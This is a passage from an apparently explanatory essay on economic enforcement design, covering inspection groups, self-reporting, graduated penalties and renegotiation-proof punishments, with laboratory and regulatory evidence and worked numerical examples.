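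Tax audits illustrate the principle too. Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993), as summarised by Cason and Gangadharan, compared auditing the later tax returns of people caught cheating with auditing their earlier ones. The threat of later audits produced less compliance, because people could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly for the next two periods. Reporting honestly now does not protect them from an audit of earlier years. But auditing earlier years requires records that inspectors can still check, and inspectors cannot go back and measure last year's emissions.

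When inspections are sometimes mistaken, compliers are more likely to be fined wrongly in the inspected group, so being in it is costly even for them. Harford (1991) adapted Harrington's model to allow for measurement error. The effect on deterrence can be small. In the example with u = 0.9, if one in ten inspections of a complying firm wrongly finds a violation, the highest cost at which a firm always complies rises from 10 to about 13.7. In the running example, false alarms weakened deterrence because the restriction already burdened compliers.

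### The scheme in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University, using the inspection rates and fines above. Each student made 61 decisions over seven sequences of periods. A sequence had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each period, which corresponds to δ = 0.9. The compliance cost and the chance of return varied between sequences.

| Compliance cost | Chance of return (u) | Predicted violations, inspected group | Observed violations, inspected group | Observed violations, lenient group |
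|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0% | 18% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0% | 22% | 73% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0% | 37% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 100% | 49% | 86% |
| 375 | 0.9 | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| 375 | 0.1 | 100% | 81% | 90% |

In all six cases, the theory predicts that everyone in the lenient group violates, and most students in that group did. In a seventh case, with a compliance cost of only 7, it predicts no violations, and the violation rate in the lenient group fell to 17 per cent.

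In the inspected group, students violated less often at every cost when return was likely, but the drop was much less sharp than predicted. At a cost of 200, they violated 37 per cent of the time when return was likely and 49 per cent when it was unlikely, whereas the theory predicts 0 and 100 per cent. The gap was only somewhat wider once students had experience, at 29 and 47 per cent in the last three sequences. At a cost of 375, a likely return also reduced violations, although the theory predicts no difference.

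Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern with a model of noisy choice, in which people make mistakes, but fewer when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. The probability that a person picks a policy with expected payoff U is proportional to exp(U/μ), where μ measures the noise. If μ is close to zero, people almost always pick the best policy, and if it is very large, they pick at random. The estimate of μ was 976 for the whole experiment, falling from 1,144 in the first four sequences to 747 in the last three.

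Students also received an income of 400 per period. When compliance cost 200 and return was likely, a student in the inspected group could expect a total of 3,123 from complying only in that group, 2,500 from never complying and 2,000 from always complying. With μ at 976, the formula implies a violation rate of 29 per cent. When return was unlikely, the expected total from complying only in the inspected group drops to 2,263 and the implied violation rate rises to 42 per cent. Both rates are lower than the observed ones, but the difference between them is close to the observed difference. Cason and Gangadharan also tested whether risk aversion could explain the results and found that it did not help.

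The regulator in Harrington's model saves money by making firms in the inspected group only just willing to comply. Cason and Gangadharan point out that noisy decision-makers would then comply only about half the time. The 64 per cent compliance calculated above, with u just over 0.222, depends on this narrow margin. A governance layer should therefore make return from the inspected group somewhat more likely than the theory requires.

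### Other rules for moving members

Greenberg adds a third group, whose members are audited in every period and can never leave. A taxpayer who cheats in the first group moves to the second, and one who cheats in the second moves to the third. A taxpayer in the second group returns to the first if an audit finds them honest.

People in the second group comply because they would otherwise lose every future opportunity to cheat, and this threat is strong enough to work with few audits. For the firm with a compliance cost of 200, an inspection rate of 0.2 in the second group is enough, compared with 0.5 in Harrington's example, if the fine is 300 in the second and third groups and a clean inspection always returns the firm to the first group. A low inspection rate also keeps people in the second group for longer, since only an inspection can release them. If taxpayers are patient enough, Greenberg's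 scheme can reduce evasion to an arbitrarily low level on a fixed budget. It can't eliminate evasion, because the third group is no worse than the first for someone who always complies.

In theory the third group stays empty, but Cason and Gangadharan note that it fills up if inspectors ever mistake compliance for a violation. Suppose the inspection rate in the first group is also 0.2, and one in twenty inspections of complying firms wrongly finds a violation. Firms that follow the equilibrium then spend about half their time complying in the second group, at risk of such a mistake. After about 140 periods, half of them will be in the third group, and eventually all will be. The regulator then has to inspect every firm in every period, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

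Friesen keeps two groups, but her regulator moves firms into the inspected group at random. Firms in the lenient group violate anyway, so inspecting them would only determine when they move, and random selection can do that without any inspections. The regulator therefore never inspects the lenient group, and it releases a firm from the inspected group as soon as an inspection finds it complying.

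Suppose the highest possible fine is 300 and the regulator wants the firm with a compliance cost of 200 to comply half the time. Without leverage, the regulator would have to inspect with probability two-thirds in half of all periods, an average of 0.333 inspections per period. Friesen's formulas give an average of 0.275 for the best version of Harrington's scheme and 0.188 for the lottery.

The lottery can't achieve high compliance rates because firms leave the inspected group so easily. This firm would comply in at most about 68 per cent of periods, even if every firm in the lenient group moved to the inspected group at once. Harrington's scheme can achieve higher rates because its regulator can make firms less likely to return to the lenient group. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared the two schemes in the laboratory and found that the lottery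 needed slightly fewer inspections. In their version of Harrington's scheme, subjects violated 88 per cent of the time in the lenient group and 25 per cent in the inspected one, similar to the rates among the Purdue students.

A regulator can also offer leniency in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Heyes describes a model he developed with Rickman in which complying with each of two rules costs a firm 15, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm accepts, because complying once costs only 15. But a firm that can comply with each rule for less than 10 would have obeyed both without the deal, and with it obeys only one.

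Schemes that reward members with leniency depend on nobody else enforcing the rules. Under many US environmental laws, private citizens can sue polluters. Heyes warns that if citizens sue over violations the regulator has chosen to overlook, their lawsuits may reduce compliance, because polluters then gain less from being in the lenient group or accepting a deal.

### When compliance costs are private

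Harrington assumed that all firms have the same compliance cost and that the regulator knows it. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold without these assumptions.

The best fine in the lenient group depends on how many firms of each kind there are, which the regulator may not know. If every firm has a compliance cost of 200, the fine should be zero, to make return to the lenient group as attractive as possible. But if some firms have a cost of only 30, they too violate in the lenient group when the fine is 50, and with u at 0.9 they spend 69 per cent of their time there. Raising the fine to 200 makes the expected fine 40, so these firms comply in both groups. Return becomes less valuable to the other firms, but they still comply in the inspected group, because the limit on c there falls from 352.5 to about 309,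 which is still above their cost of 200.

Harford and Harrington (1991) pointed out that sorting firms by record also makes the total cost of reducing pollution higher than necessary, because two firms with identical costs control pollution by different amounts if they are in different groups. They found that adjusting the pollution standard as well can often make up for this.

### Evidence from regulated firms

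Regulators seem to use records this way. Helland (1998) found that inspectors in the US pulp and paper industry visited a firm more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. Eckert (2004) found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly. Compliance is harder to measure than inspection, because regulators usually count a firm as compliant until they learn otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, an investigative agency of the US Congress, that only 3 per cent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Actual compliance may therefore have been lower than the rate Harrington set out to explain.

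Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, provide the strongest evidence that records matter. They estimated a model of when plants invest in pollution control, given that regulators can designate them high priority violators. The model implies that pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if regulators ignored past conduct but collected the same amount in fines. To keep damage constant, regulators would have to raise fines by 519 per cent. These figures reflect every way regulators respond to past conduct, including higher penalties for repeated violations, so they do not isolate the effect of inspections. Most plants found the designation itself burdensome, apart from the fines and the investment. The designation may therefore also deter plants that intend to comply, unlike Harrington's inspected group.

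### Reporting one's own violations

A governance layer can also let members keep or regain good standing by reporting their own violations. In Kaplow and Shavell's (1994) single-period model, a violator who confesses pays a fine equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, so violating is no more attractive than before. The authority also doesn't have to inspect anyone who confesses.

*Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) adds voluntary disclosure to Harrington's model of two groups. Firms in the model can violate deliberately, by not controlling their pollution, or accidentally, through a spill they discover only if they pay for an audit. A firm in the inspected group can return to the other group by passing an inspection or by cleaning up and disclosing a spill.

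The possibility of accidents leads some firms to control their pollution even in the lenient group, to avoid being moved to the inspected one. In Stafford's numerical example, spills occur in 5 per cent of periods, the fine for an undisclosed spill is 10,000, and the inspection rate is 5 per cent in the lenient group and 25 per cent in the inspected group. A firm that controls its pollution but never looks for spills can expect to pay fines of 25 per period in the lenient group and 125 in the inspected group. Being moved therefore makes the firm worse off even if it never violates deliberately.

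Rewarding firms for disclosing their own violations can undo this. Suppose a firm that discloses a spill pays only 100 and has an 80 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group. Some firms then stop controlling their pollution in the lenient group, because it is now easier to get back into it. Other firms, which used to violate in both groups, start controlling their pollution and looking for spills while in the inspected group, since disclosure doesn't help a firm if an inspector also finds a deliberate violation. Each response occurs over a fairly small range of costs. Which response is larger depends on how many firms have costs in those ranges, and Stafford had no data on this.

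The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a similar arrangement since 1995. To qualify, a firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it, normally within 60 days, and not have committed the same violation at that site in the past three years. The agency then waives the punitive part of the penalty but can still recover whatever the firm saved by violating, so that firms can't profit from deliberately violating and then confessing. Stafford found that in practice 97 per cent of the disclosures with penalty data from 2001 to 2005 led to a complete waiver.

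About 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities that the EPA regulated used the policy in 2005. In earlier work, Stafford found that disclosure reduced a facility's chance of a later inspection, but that the federal policy had no significant effect on overall compliance with hazardous waste rules. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that most early disclosures concerned reporting and record-keeping, and suggested that firms might confess to minor violations to distract regulators from serious ones. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that where deterrence is already weak, reducing penalties for corporations that report themselves can make misconduct more profitable and increase the harm it does.

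## Deciding whether penalties should rise with repeated violations

Most of the sanctions discussed so far treat a tenth violation like a first. Abreu's theory gives no reason to do otherwise, because one punishment per member can deter violations of every size. Nevertheless, many governance layers begin with a warning or a token fine and reserve suspension or expulsion for members that violate again. Many people who study commons or regulators support such graduated sanctions, but economists have struggled to justify them.

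### Low first penalties in long-lived commons

Much of the support for rising penalties goes back to Ostrom (1990), who studied irrigation systems, pastures and other shared resources that their users had managed for generations. She drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted, and the fifth is graduated sanctions. Users who broke a rule were likely to face a penalty that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence, and first penalties were surprisingly low. She called the list "still quite speculative" and did not claim that any principle was necessary.

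One of her cases is a federation of nine zanjeras, which are irrigation societies in the Philippines. Their members rebuild a river dam by hand, in some years three or four times. Zanjera by-laws usually allow expulsion and confiscation of land, but the ordinary penalty for missing a work day is a fine. In 1980 members owed about 39 days of work each and turned up for about 94 per cent of them. Only one of the nine societies had serious trouble collecting fines.

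Ostrom explains the low penalties with Margaret Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to comply as long as they believe that most others do, and enforcement reassures them that they are not being taken for suckers. A neighbour caught breaking a rule is often someone who normally complies but has run into a severe problem. A small penalty is enough to remind that person to comply, whereas a large one may cause resentment and make them less willing to comply in future. But repeated violations threaten everyone's confidence that others are complying, so the users raise the penalty.

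Even when the fine was low, offenders also lost their reputation for reliability, and users who caught them might take back what they had gained. Taking back the gain can greatly reduce the penalty a group needs. Suppose that g is 6, δ is 0.9 and neighbours detect nine violations in ten. If violators keep their gains, the penalty must be at least 6/(0.9 × 0.9), or 7.4. If detected violators lose the gain immediately, they profit only when nobody notices, and a penalty of 0.74 is enough.

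Large fines may also discourage monitoring. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) describes a game by Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer can steal water while the next in line decides whether to watch. Suppose the first farmer gains 6 by stealing, and watching costs the second farmer 1, catches 80 per cent of thefts and earns 5 for each catch. In equilibrium the first farmer steals a quarter of the time, because at that rate the second is indifferent between watching and not watching. Doubling the fine from 12 to 24 halves the time spent watching, from 62.5 to 31.25 per cent, and leaves theft unchanged. The result changes if watchers keep a share of the fine, as guards did in the Spanish irrigation systems Ostrom studied.

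These reasons support small penalties, but they do not by themselves show that penalties should rise. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) looked for rising penalties in the written rules of 24 historical commons, some with records spanning more than six centuries, and found few. The ratio of graduated sanctions was 0.07 in the Dutch commons, 0.01 in the Spanish ones and zero in the English ones. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any sanction.

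Penalties for repeat offences could rise steeply. In 1806 the Dutch common of Raalterwoold fined people 2 guilders for a first offence of collecting manure, 6 for a second and 12 for every one after that. Coevorden, the common that used graduated sanctions most, applied a quarter of them to just three dangers to crops and livestock: unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses and neglected fences and ditches. Written rules do not record informal leniency, so officials may have let first offenders off more often than the archives suggest. But these commons lasted for generations, mostly without formal graduated sanctions, so such sanctions cannot be necessary for a common to survive.

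### The enforcement pyramid

For regulators, the standard argument comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. A firm that starts cooperating gets cooperation in return, as under tit-for-tat.

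They give several reasons for starting gently. Persuasion is cheap, while a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment can also destroy goodwill. Braithwaite concluded from interviews with managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies that many care about doing right as well as about profit, and that they resent inspectors who assume the worst. Inspectors who begin with friendly persuasion also learn more, because staff tell them where the problems are.

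The higher levels exist because some firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an official's estimate from wartime price control in the United States that 20 per cent of firms would comply unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade the rules. The other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the evaders was credible.

A ladder of penalties can make that threat more credible than a single drastic penalty. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use it for a minor breach, and the station knows this. With intermediate penalties, the regulator always has a next step it could plausibly take. Ayres and Braithwaite also predict that a more severe penalty at the top will lead more firms to settle at the lowest step.

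### What a costless warning permits

Persuasion and warning letters may not make a self-interested member worse off. Suppose the governance layer in the running example issues only a warning for a first violation and cancels the warning after k periods without a detected violation. If it detects another violation while the warning is active, it restricts the member for three periods, after which the member returns with a clean record.

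The restriction deters violations only while a warning is active. If detection is certain and k is 4, the member violates, complies for four periods until the warning lapses, and then violates again, so it violates in one period in five. This cycle is worth about 114.7 to the member, compared with 100 for steady compliance. If the detection probability p is 0.5, the member commits two violations on average before it receives a warning and then complies for four periods, so it violates in about one period in three.

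A longer warning makes violations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With certain detection and k = 9, the member violates in one period out of ten. Steady compliance fails the one-shot deviation test for any k, because a member that intends to comply from now on loses nothing by being under a warning and so gains the full 6 from a single violation.

To pass, the first rung must impose a loss of at least g/(pδ), measured at the start of the next period, on a member that violates once and then complies. In the running example, the minimum loss is 6.7 if detection is certain and 13.3 if p is 0.5. The severity of the later rungs does not enter the formula, because such a member never reaches them.

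This limits what a tall pyramid can achieve. A severe top penalty gives firms a reason to comply soon after a warning, but by then they have already gained from violating. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a version of this problem, which they attribute to Langbein and Kerwin. If enforcement begins with negotiation, a firm may profit by delaying compliance until the regulator asks for it. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to raise penalties and inspect more often when firms hold out. This deters firms from ignoring the warning, but not from waiting for it before they comply. The opportunity to delay can recur, as in their example of nursing home inspection, where inspectors visit, agree on a plan, check on it for a month or two, and then stay away for a year or two before starting again.

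### Making the first rung costly

The governance layer can make the warning itself burdensome. Over a four-period warning, a burden of about 1.9 per period is enough when detection is certain, and about 3.9 is enough when p = 0.5. Closer inspection can impose this burden if it takes up the member's time or interrupts its work. As with Harrington's inspected group, inspections that place no burden on a complying member do not help.

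Once the warning carries a burden, the next penalty has to be heavier. With p = 0.5, a member in the first period of its warning already expects three more periods of burden, a loss of 10.5 valued at the start of the next period. A restriction that replaces the rest of the warning must impose a loss 13.3 larger than that, or 23.8 in all. It therefore has to last five periods, whereas three were enough to deter a member in good standing. This reason for escalation applies even to purely self-interested members, if they can still violate while under a first sanction.

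False alarms can also help a warning deter violations, because a false alarm brings only a warning for a member in good standing but a restriction for one already under a warning. In the running example, with p = 0.5 and a false-alarm probability q of 0.05, this added risk is too small to deter a first violation. Even if warnings last eight periods and the next rung is permanent exclusion, the expected loss from a first violation is only 4.1, against a gain of 6. The ladder can work if the governance layer inspects warned members twice as often, which doubles their chances of both detection and false alarm, but the restriction must then last 19 periods.

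A complying member then averages 9.33 per period, which is the limit derived in the section on mistakes for any sanction that works by lowering payoffs. A ladder of penalties cannot raise the average above this limit and still deter first violations, because the first penalty must lower the violator's payoff by the same amount whether it is a restriction, a burden or the risk of something worse.

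### A counter that never resets

In *From Firms to Computation*, a paper on AI governance, Harré (2025) adds graduated sanctions to a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in jail. Each player serves one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Defecting therefore saves a year whatever the other player does. A counter records each player's past defections, and a player who defects serves an extra λ years for each one on the counter. When the extra time exceeds one year, defecting brings a longer sentence than cooperating.

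The first defection carries no penalty. With λ = 0.4, the second adds 0.4 years, the third 0.8 and the fourth 1.2. If the other player does not retaliate, a self-interested player defects three times, saving 1.8 years in all, and then cooperates. Harré argues that forward-looking agents will avoid building up a record even when early penalties are light. The payoffs do not support this, because a player with a long record receives no extra penalty as long as it cooperates.

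The counter in the model never clears. Harré suggests letting it fade over time to forgive occasional lapses, but does not work out the consequences. Suppose it drops by one after every four clean rounds. A player can then defect once in every five rounds indefinitely, as with the warning that carries no penalty. If the counter never clears, a player who defects by mistake in 5 per cent of rounds will have about 50 defections on record after 1,000 rounds, and the next mistake will bring a 20-year penalty, although defecting saves only one year. A counter that clears therefore needs a first step that carries a penalty, while a permanent one needs a cap or some other allowance for mistakes.

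### Why penalties might fall

The basic economic model does not support raising penalties for repeat offences. If a fine of g/p, the gain from an offence divided by the chance of detection, deters the first offence, it also deters the second. In some models, the penalty should fall. Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, argues that the authorities detect repeat offenders more easily. If a record raises the chance of detection from 0.25 to 0.5, the fine needed to deter a gain of 6 falls from 24 to 12. By the same reasoning, a governance layer that inspects members with poor records more often can deter them with smaller fines.

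Another argument starts from offenders' limited wealth. In *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons 2001), people have two chances to offend and a fixed amount of wealth, so a larger fine for the first offence leaves less for the second. The government wants to deter both offences with as little detection as possible. Suppose each offence gains the offender 6, wealth is 20 and nobody discounts the future.

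| Fine for first offence | Fine for second offence | Least p that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 20 | No p is high enough |

Taking all of a person's wealth for the first offence works best, even though someone convicted once will then offend again at no risk. The prospect of that second offence adds 6p to the expected gain from the first, but the expected fine rises by 10p compared with the equal split. In *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, Emons (2004) finds that a government interested in revenue would keep to this scheme after the first crime if the gain or the harm from the crime is not too large. Otherwise, equal fines are best.

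The result depends on people having only two chances to offend. In Endres and Rundshagen's *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (2016), an offender's career continues with a fixed probability each period. Suppose the probability is 0.9, p is 0.5 and the fines are again 20 for the first conviction and nothing afterwards. A person who keeps offending pays once and then faces no further fines, so the average expected fine is only 1.8 per period. Anyone who gains more than that from an offence will offend in every period. A flat fine of 3.6 for every conviction would deter the same people.

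Endres and Rundshagen consider an authority that wants to hold crime to a chosen level with as little punishment as possible, when some people gain so much from crime that even the maximum penalty does not deter them. They find that penalties should then rise with the offender's record, starting at zero and ending at the maximum, with at most one intermediate penalty between them. Penalties for later offences fall on fewer people than penalties for first offences, which fall on everyone who still offends. Shifting punishment from first offences to later ones allows more first crimes but reduces the total punishment enough to make up for it.

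The model limits the size of each penalty rather than the offender's lifetime total. This suits a governance layer whose sanctions withhold future earnings, because a member that returns to good standing has something to lose again. But convictions in the model stay on the record permanently, so an offender goes through the unpunished stage only once. If a return path clears the record, each returning member can again commit violations without punishment. The authority in the model also accepts some crime, while a governance layer meant to make every member comply must punish the first violation.

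Accidental offences provide another argument for rising penalties. *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) finds that when law-abiding people may offend by mistake, penalties should fall with repeated offences if the gain from a deliberate offence is small and rise if it is large. In this model, rising penalties make honesty more attractive because honest people pay less for a single accident, though they don't make a life of crime less attractive. *Sanctions for repeat offenders* (2017) uses a similar model and finds that constant, rising or falling penalties can each be best, depending on how wealthy people are.

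Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, reviews these arguments and finds none entirely satisfactory. He also lists models in which penalties rise because offenders learn to avoid detection, or because a conviction has damaged their prospects of legal work, leaving them less to lose. He then proposes what seems the most natural justification. An enforcer that does not know how much people gain from offending can start with a low penalty and raise it only for those who reveal a high gain by offending.

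His own model gives this idea little support. In a two-period example, every offence causes harm of 10 and the enforcer detects them all. Forty per cent of people gain 2 from each offence, 40 per cent gain 6, and the other 20 per cent cannot be deterred. Each unit of punishment adds 1 to society's losses. A penalty of 12 for the first offence and none for the second deters everyone who can be deterred, and the total loss from harm and punishment is 6.4 per person. With no penalty for the first offence and 6 for the second, the loss is 13.2, because everyone offends in the first period. With no penalties at all, it is 20.

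The rising scheme has one period without deterrence and one with it, so for any numbers in the model its cost is exactly halfway between those of the other two schemes and never lower than both. Miceli excludes the option of no penalties as uninteresting, and only then can the rising scheme have the lowest cost. Uncertainty about gains is therefore not enough to justify rising penalties in this model.

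### When leniency is worth its price

The size of members' gains from violating matters more when false alarms are possible, because the sanctions that deter violations then sometimes fall on complying members. By the formula in the section on mistakes, a complying member loses at least 0.67 per period if sanctions are to deter a gain of 6, but only 0.22 if they are to deter a gain of 2. If few members have the larger gain, the group may prefer a light first sanction that deters most members and a heavier second one that limits how often the rest violate.

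The same trade-off applies to members that would comply even without a penalty, like Ostrom's quasi-voluntary compliers. Suppose the governance layer responds to a first alarm with a four-period warning that carries no penalty, and to a second with four periods of restriction. A member that never violates deliberately averages 9.89 per period, compared with 9.20 if every alarm brings four periods of restriction. With the warning, however, a self-interested member violates in almost a third of all periods. If each violation reduces the others' combined payoff by 10, leniency does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 18 per cent of members exploit it.

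This calculation leaves out resentment. The case for leniency is stronger if harsh treatment makes people who complied willingly start to weigh whether compliance benefits them. Ostrom relies on this effect, as do Ayres and Braithwaite. The calculation also assumes that the share of exploiters stays fixed, but visible unpunished violations could increase that share if people comply only while others do.

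Members that are still learning the rules are easier to accommodate. A penalty cannot deter a member that does not know an act is forbidden, and the first sanction may be how it finds out. The governance layer can give each member one free warning that stays on its record permanently. Later restrictions can still end after a fixed time, but the member returns with the warning still on its record. A self-interested newcomer will take advantage of the free warning, but can do so only once.

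### Tests of graduated sanctions

Van Klingeren and Buskens (2023), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated sanctions, which depended on a person's history, with strict ones in a laboratory experiment. Subjects played a common-pool resource game in which they could sanction one another. The experimenters imposed the type of sanction in some groups and let the subjects choose it in others. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term, but the evidence that chosen sanctions work better than imposed ones was mixed.

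That result fits the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, where leniency was profitable when cooperation was very valuable but lost money when few partners cooperated. Graduated sanctions probably have the same weakness in groups where most members do not intend to cooperate.

Evidence on regulators is less direct. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on a study of 96 Australian agencies, which identified a cluster that had enormous powers, such as the power to close a business or halt an oil rig, but almost never used them. They called these agencies "benign big guns". This fits their prediction that severe powers make persuasion work, but the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency might also leave its powers unused because the industry has captured it, or because the powers are too drastic to use.

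On his website, John Braithwaite cites later work as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues. But *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) notes that regulators have found it hard to escalate gradually. Agencies that adopt the pyramid may therefore not be following it, which makes its effects hard to test. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the "benign big gun" as a general theory of regulating social action. It cites research on resistance movements, which found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded twice as often as armed ones and were less effective when they had a violent wing.

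The study of US polluters by Blundell and colleagues supports basing sanctions on a violator's past record, although it does not separate the effect of rising penalties from that of closer inspection. In Quebec, demerit points deterred only drivers who already had many, as one would expect if escalating penalties mainly deter people who are close to a severe one.

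## Ensuring that sanctions are imposed and lifted as promised

Most of the calculations so far assume that the governance layer follows its own rules, but the people who run it may have reasons not to. If a sanction requires effort or money from them, they may prefer to waive it. If they profit from it, they may keep it in place after the member has done what the return path requires.

Members who foresee this have less reason to comply. In the running example with certain detection, two periods of restriction reduce a violator's payoff by 10.26 in present value, while the violation gains it 6. A governance layer that waives more than about 41 per cent of its sanctions therefore no longer deters anyone. A restricted member that can buy its way back will pay up to 54 if it trusts the governance layer to restore its standing. It will pay at most 27 if it expects the governance layer to do so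 only half the time, and nothing if it expects never to return.

### Why the parties may cancel a punishment

Subgame perfection excludes threats that a player would abandon alone, but it still allows threats that the players would agree to abandon. In the first section, two players who met exactly twice could cooperate in the first meeting because they planned to play a good equilibrium in the second if nobody had cheated and a bad one if somebody had. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) uses a similar example, in which each player gets 3 in the good equilibrium and 1 in the bad one.

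Now suppose they can talk before the second meeting. If one of them has cheated, both would still rather have 3 than 1, so they agree to overlook it. But then cheating goes unpunished, so they cannot cooperate in the first meeting either.

An equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not agree to cancel its punishments. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) gives the standard minimum requirement, weak renegotiation-proofness. The equilibrium must be subgame-perfect, and what it prescribes after one history must never be worse for both players than what it prescribes after another. Grim trigger fails because permanent mutual defection is worse for both players than the cooperation they started with.

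### Penance

A punishment can survive renegotiation if the injured party gains from it. For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. After a violation, the violator does penance by cooperating for one period while the injured player defects. Then both cooperate again. If the violator refuses, the penance starts over.

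A player who cheats gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next period, so cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 2/3. A violator who refuses penance earns 1 instead of 0 now, but loses 3 by having to serve it in the next period, so serving it immediately requires only that δ be at least 1/3. The injured player earns 5 during the penance and would earn only 3 if both players agreed to cancel it, so that player has no reason to agree. Abreu's stick-and-carrot punishment also imposes the losses first, but it hurts all players, so they would all gain by skipping it.

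Farrell claimed in early notes that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could not be renegotiation-proof. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that it could, using equilibria in which "the punishing player always profits by carrying out the punishment". Farrell and Maskin (1989) accept the correction in a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, and note that renegotiation-proof cooperation requires no more patience than subgame-perfect cooperation.

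In the game above, grim trigger needs a δ of only 1/2, so the players can do better than one period of penance. Two periods lower the threshold to about 0.577. At exactly 1/2, an odder scheme works, in which the violator earns 0 for two periods, then 5 at the injured player's expense, and 3 from then on. For the violator, this is worth no more than permanent mutual defection. Yet at every stage one player would lose by going straight back to cooperation, so the two never agree to end the punishment early.

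The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually easy case. Farrell and Maskin prove that patient players can sustain a pair of payoffs if, for each player, there is some way of playing that holds that player below its agreed payoff, even if it responds as well as it can, and gives the other player at least its own agreed payoff. These conditions are harder to meet for two firms that compete by choosing quantities, because the injured firm has to produce so much to hold down the cheat's profit that it also reduces its own. Such firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If they compete on price, each must get almost a third.

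In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the winner gets 1 and both players get 0 if they match, no cooperation survives. Two players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but they can only average the 1/3 they get by playing at random. Whatever the injured player does, the violator can earn at least as much as the injured player by responding well.

An enforcer will also carry out a threat if it loses nothing by doing so. Ray describes a lender who can choose which of two projects a borrower invests in. The worse project earns the borrower less but pays the lender the same interest, so the lender can credibly threaten to insist on it after a default. Suppose a fixed penalty alone makes the borrower repay loans of up to 100, and this threat raises that limit by a fifth for each period further from the end. The limit is then 100 in the last period, 120 in the one before and 144 in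 the one before that. But if the worse project can absorb only 130, the lender would lose interest by insisting on it in place of a loan of 144. The threat is then no longer credible, and one period earlier still the limit drops back to 100.

### What the parties could agree to instead

Some poor arrangements are weakly renegotiation-proof. Mutual defection forever is one, because players who always defect have no better part of their own plan to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, which also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium be better for both players. Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, including the one between firms that compete on price.

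Their survey of rival definitions shows how much depends on what the parties believe they could agree to:

- Bernheim and Ray, who arrived at the weak version independently, strengthen it in a way that some set of equilibria always satisfies.
- Pearce allows punishments that hurt everyone, and has the players reject one only if another arrangement would treat them better even at its worst.
- DeMarzo assumes that any player can later insist on going back to the original agreement, so a waiver lasts only as long as everybody involved keeps gaining from it.

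Under Pearce's definition, the loss from renegotiation shrinks to zero as players become more patient. Under DeMarzo's, every efficient outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff remains possible.

Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, make the negotiation itself part of the game, which none of these definitions does. At the end of a period, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or refuses. Because proposing to cancel a punishment is then an action in the game, the players can punish whoever proposes it and reward whoever refuses it.

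Suppose that δ is 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma above and that the punishment for cheating is six periods of mutual defection, followed by cooperation. Each player then averages about 2.06 per period, while returning to cooperation immediately would give both 3. But suppose also that a player who proposes an immediate return and is refused must do four periods of penance. The other player would refuse, because refusing gives an average of 3.7 instead of 3. The proposer would average 1.97, which is less than the 2.06 from going through with the punishment, so neither player proposes. A punishment that is bad for both can therefore survive, although it fails the test of weak renegotiation-proofness.

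Safronov and Strulovici find that when players are patient and can negotiate often, any payoffs above 1 each can survive in this prisoner's dilemma. Threats can therefore remain credible, but players can also stay stuck in a bad arrangement even though they are free to negotiate a better one. If both players have the same favourite outcome, only that outcome survives, so they cannot punish each other. A governance layer can help its threats survive negotiation by rewarding officials who report an offer to drop a case.

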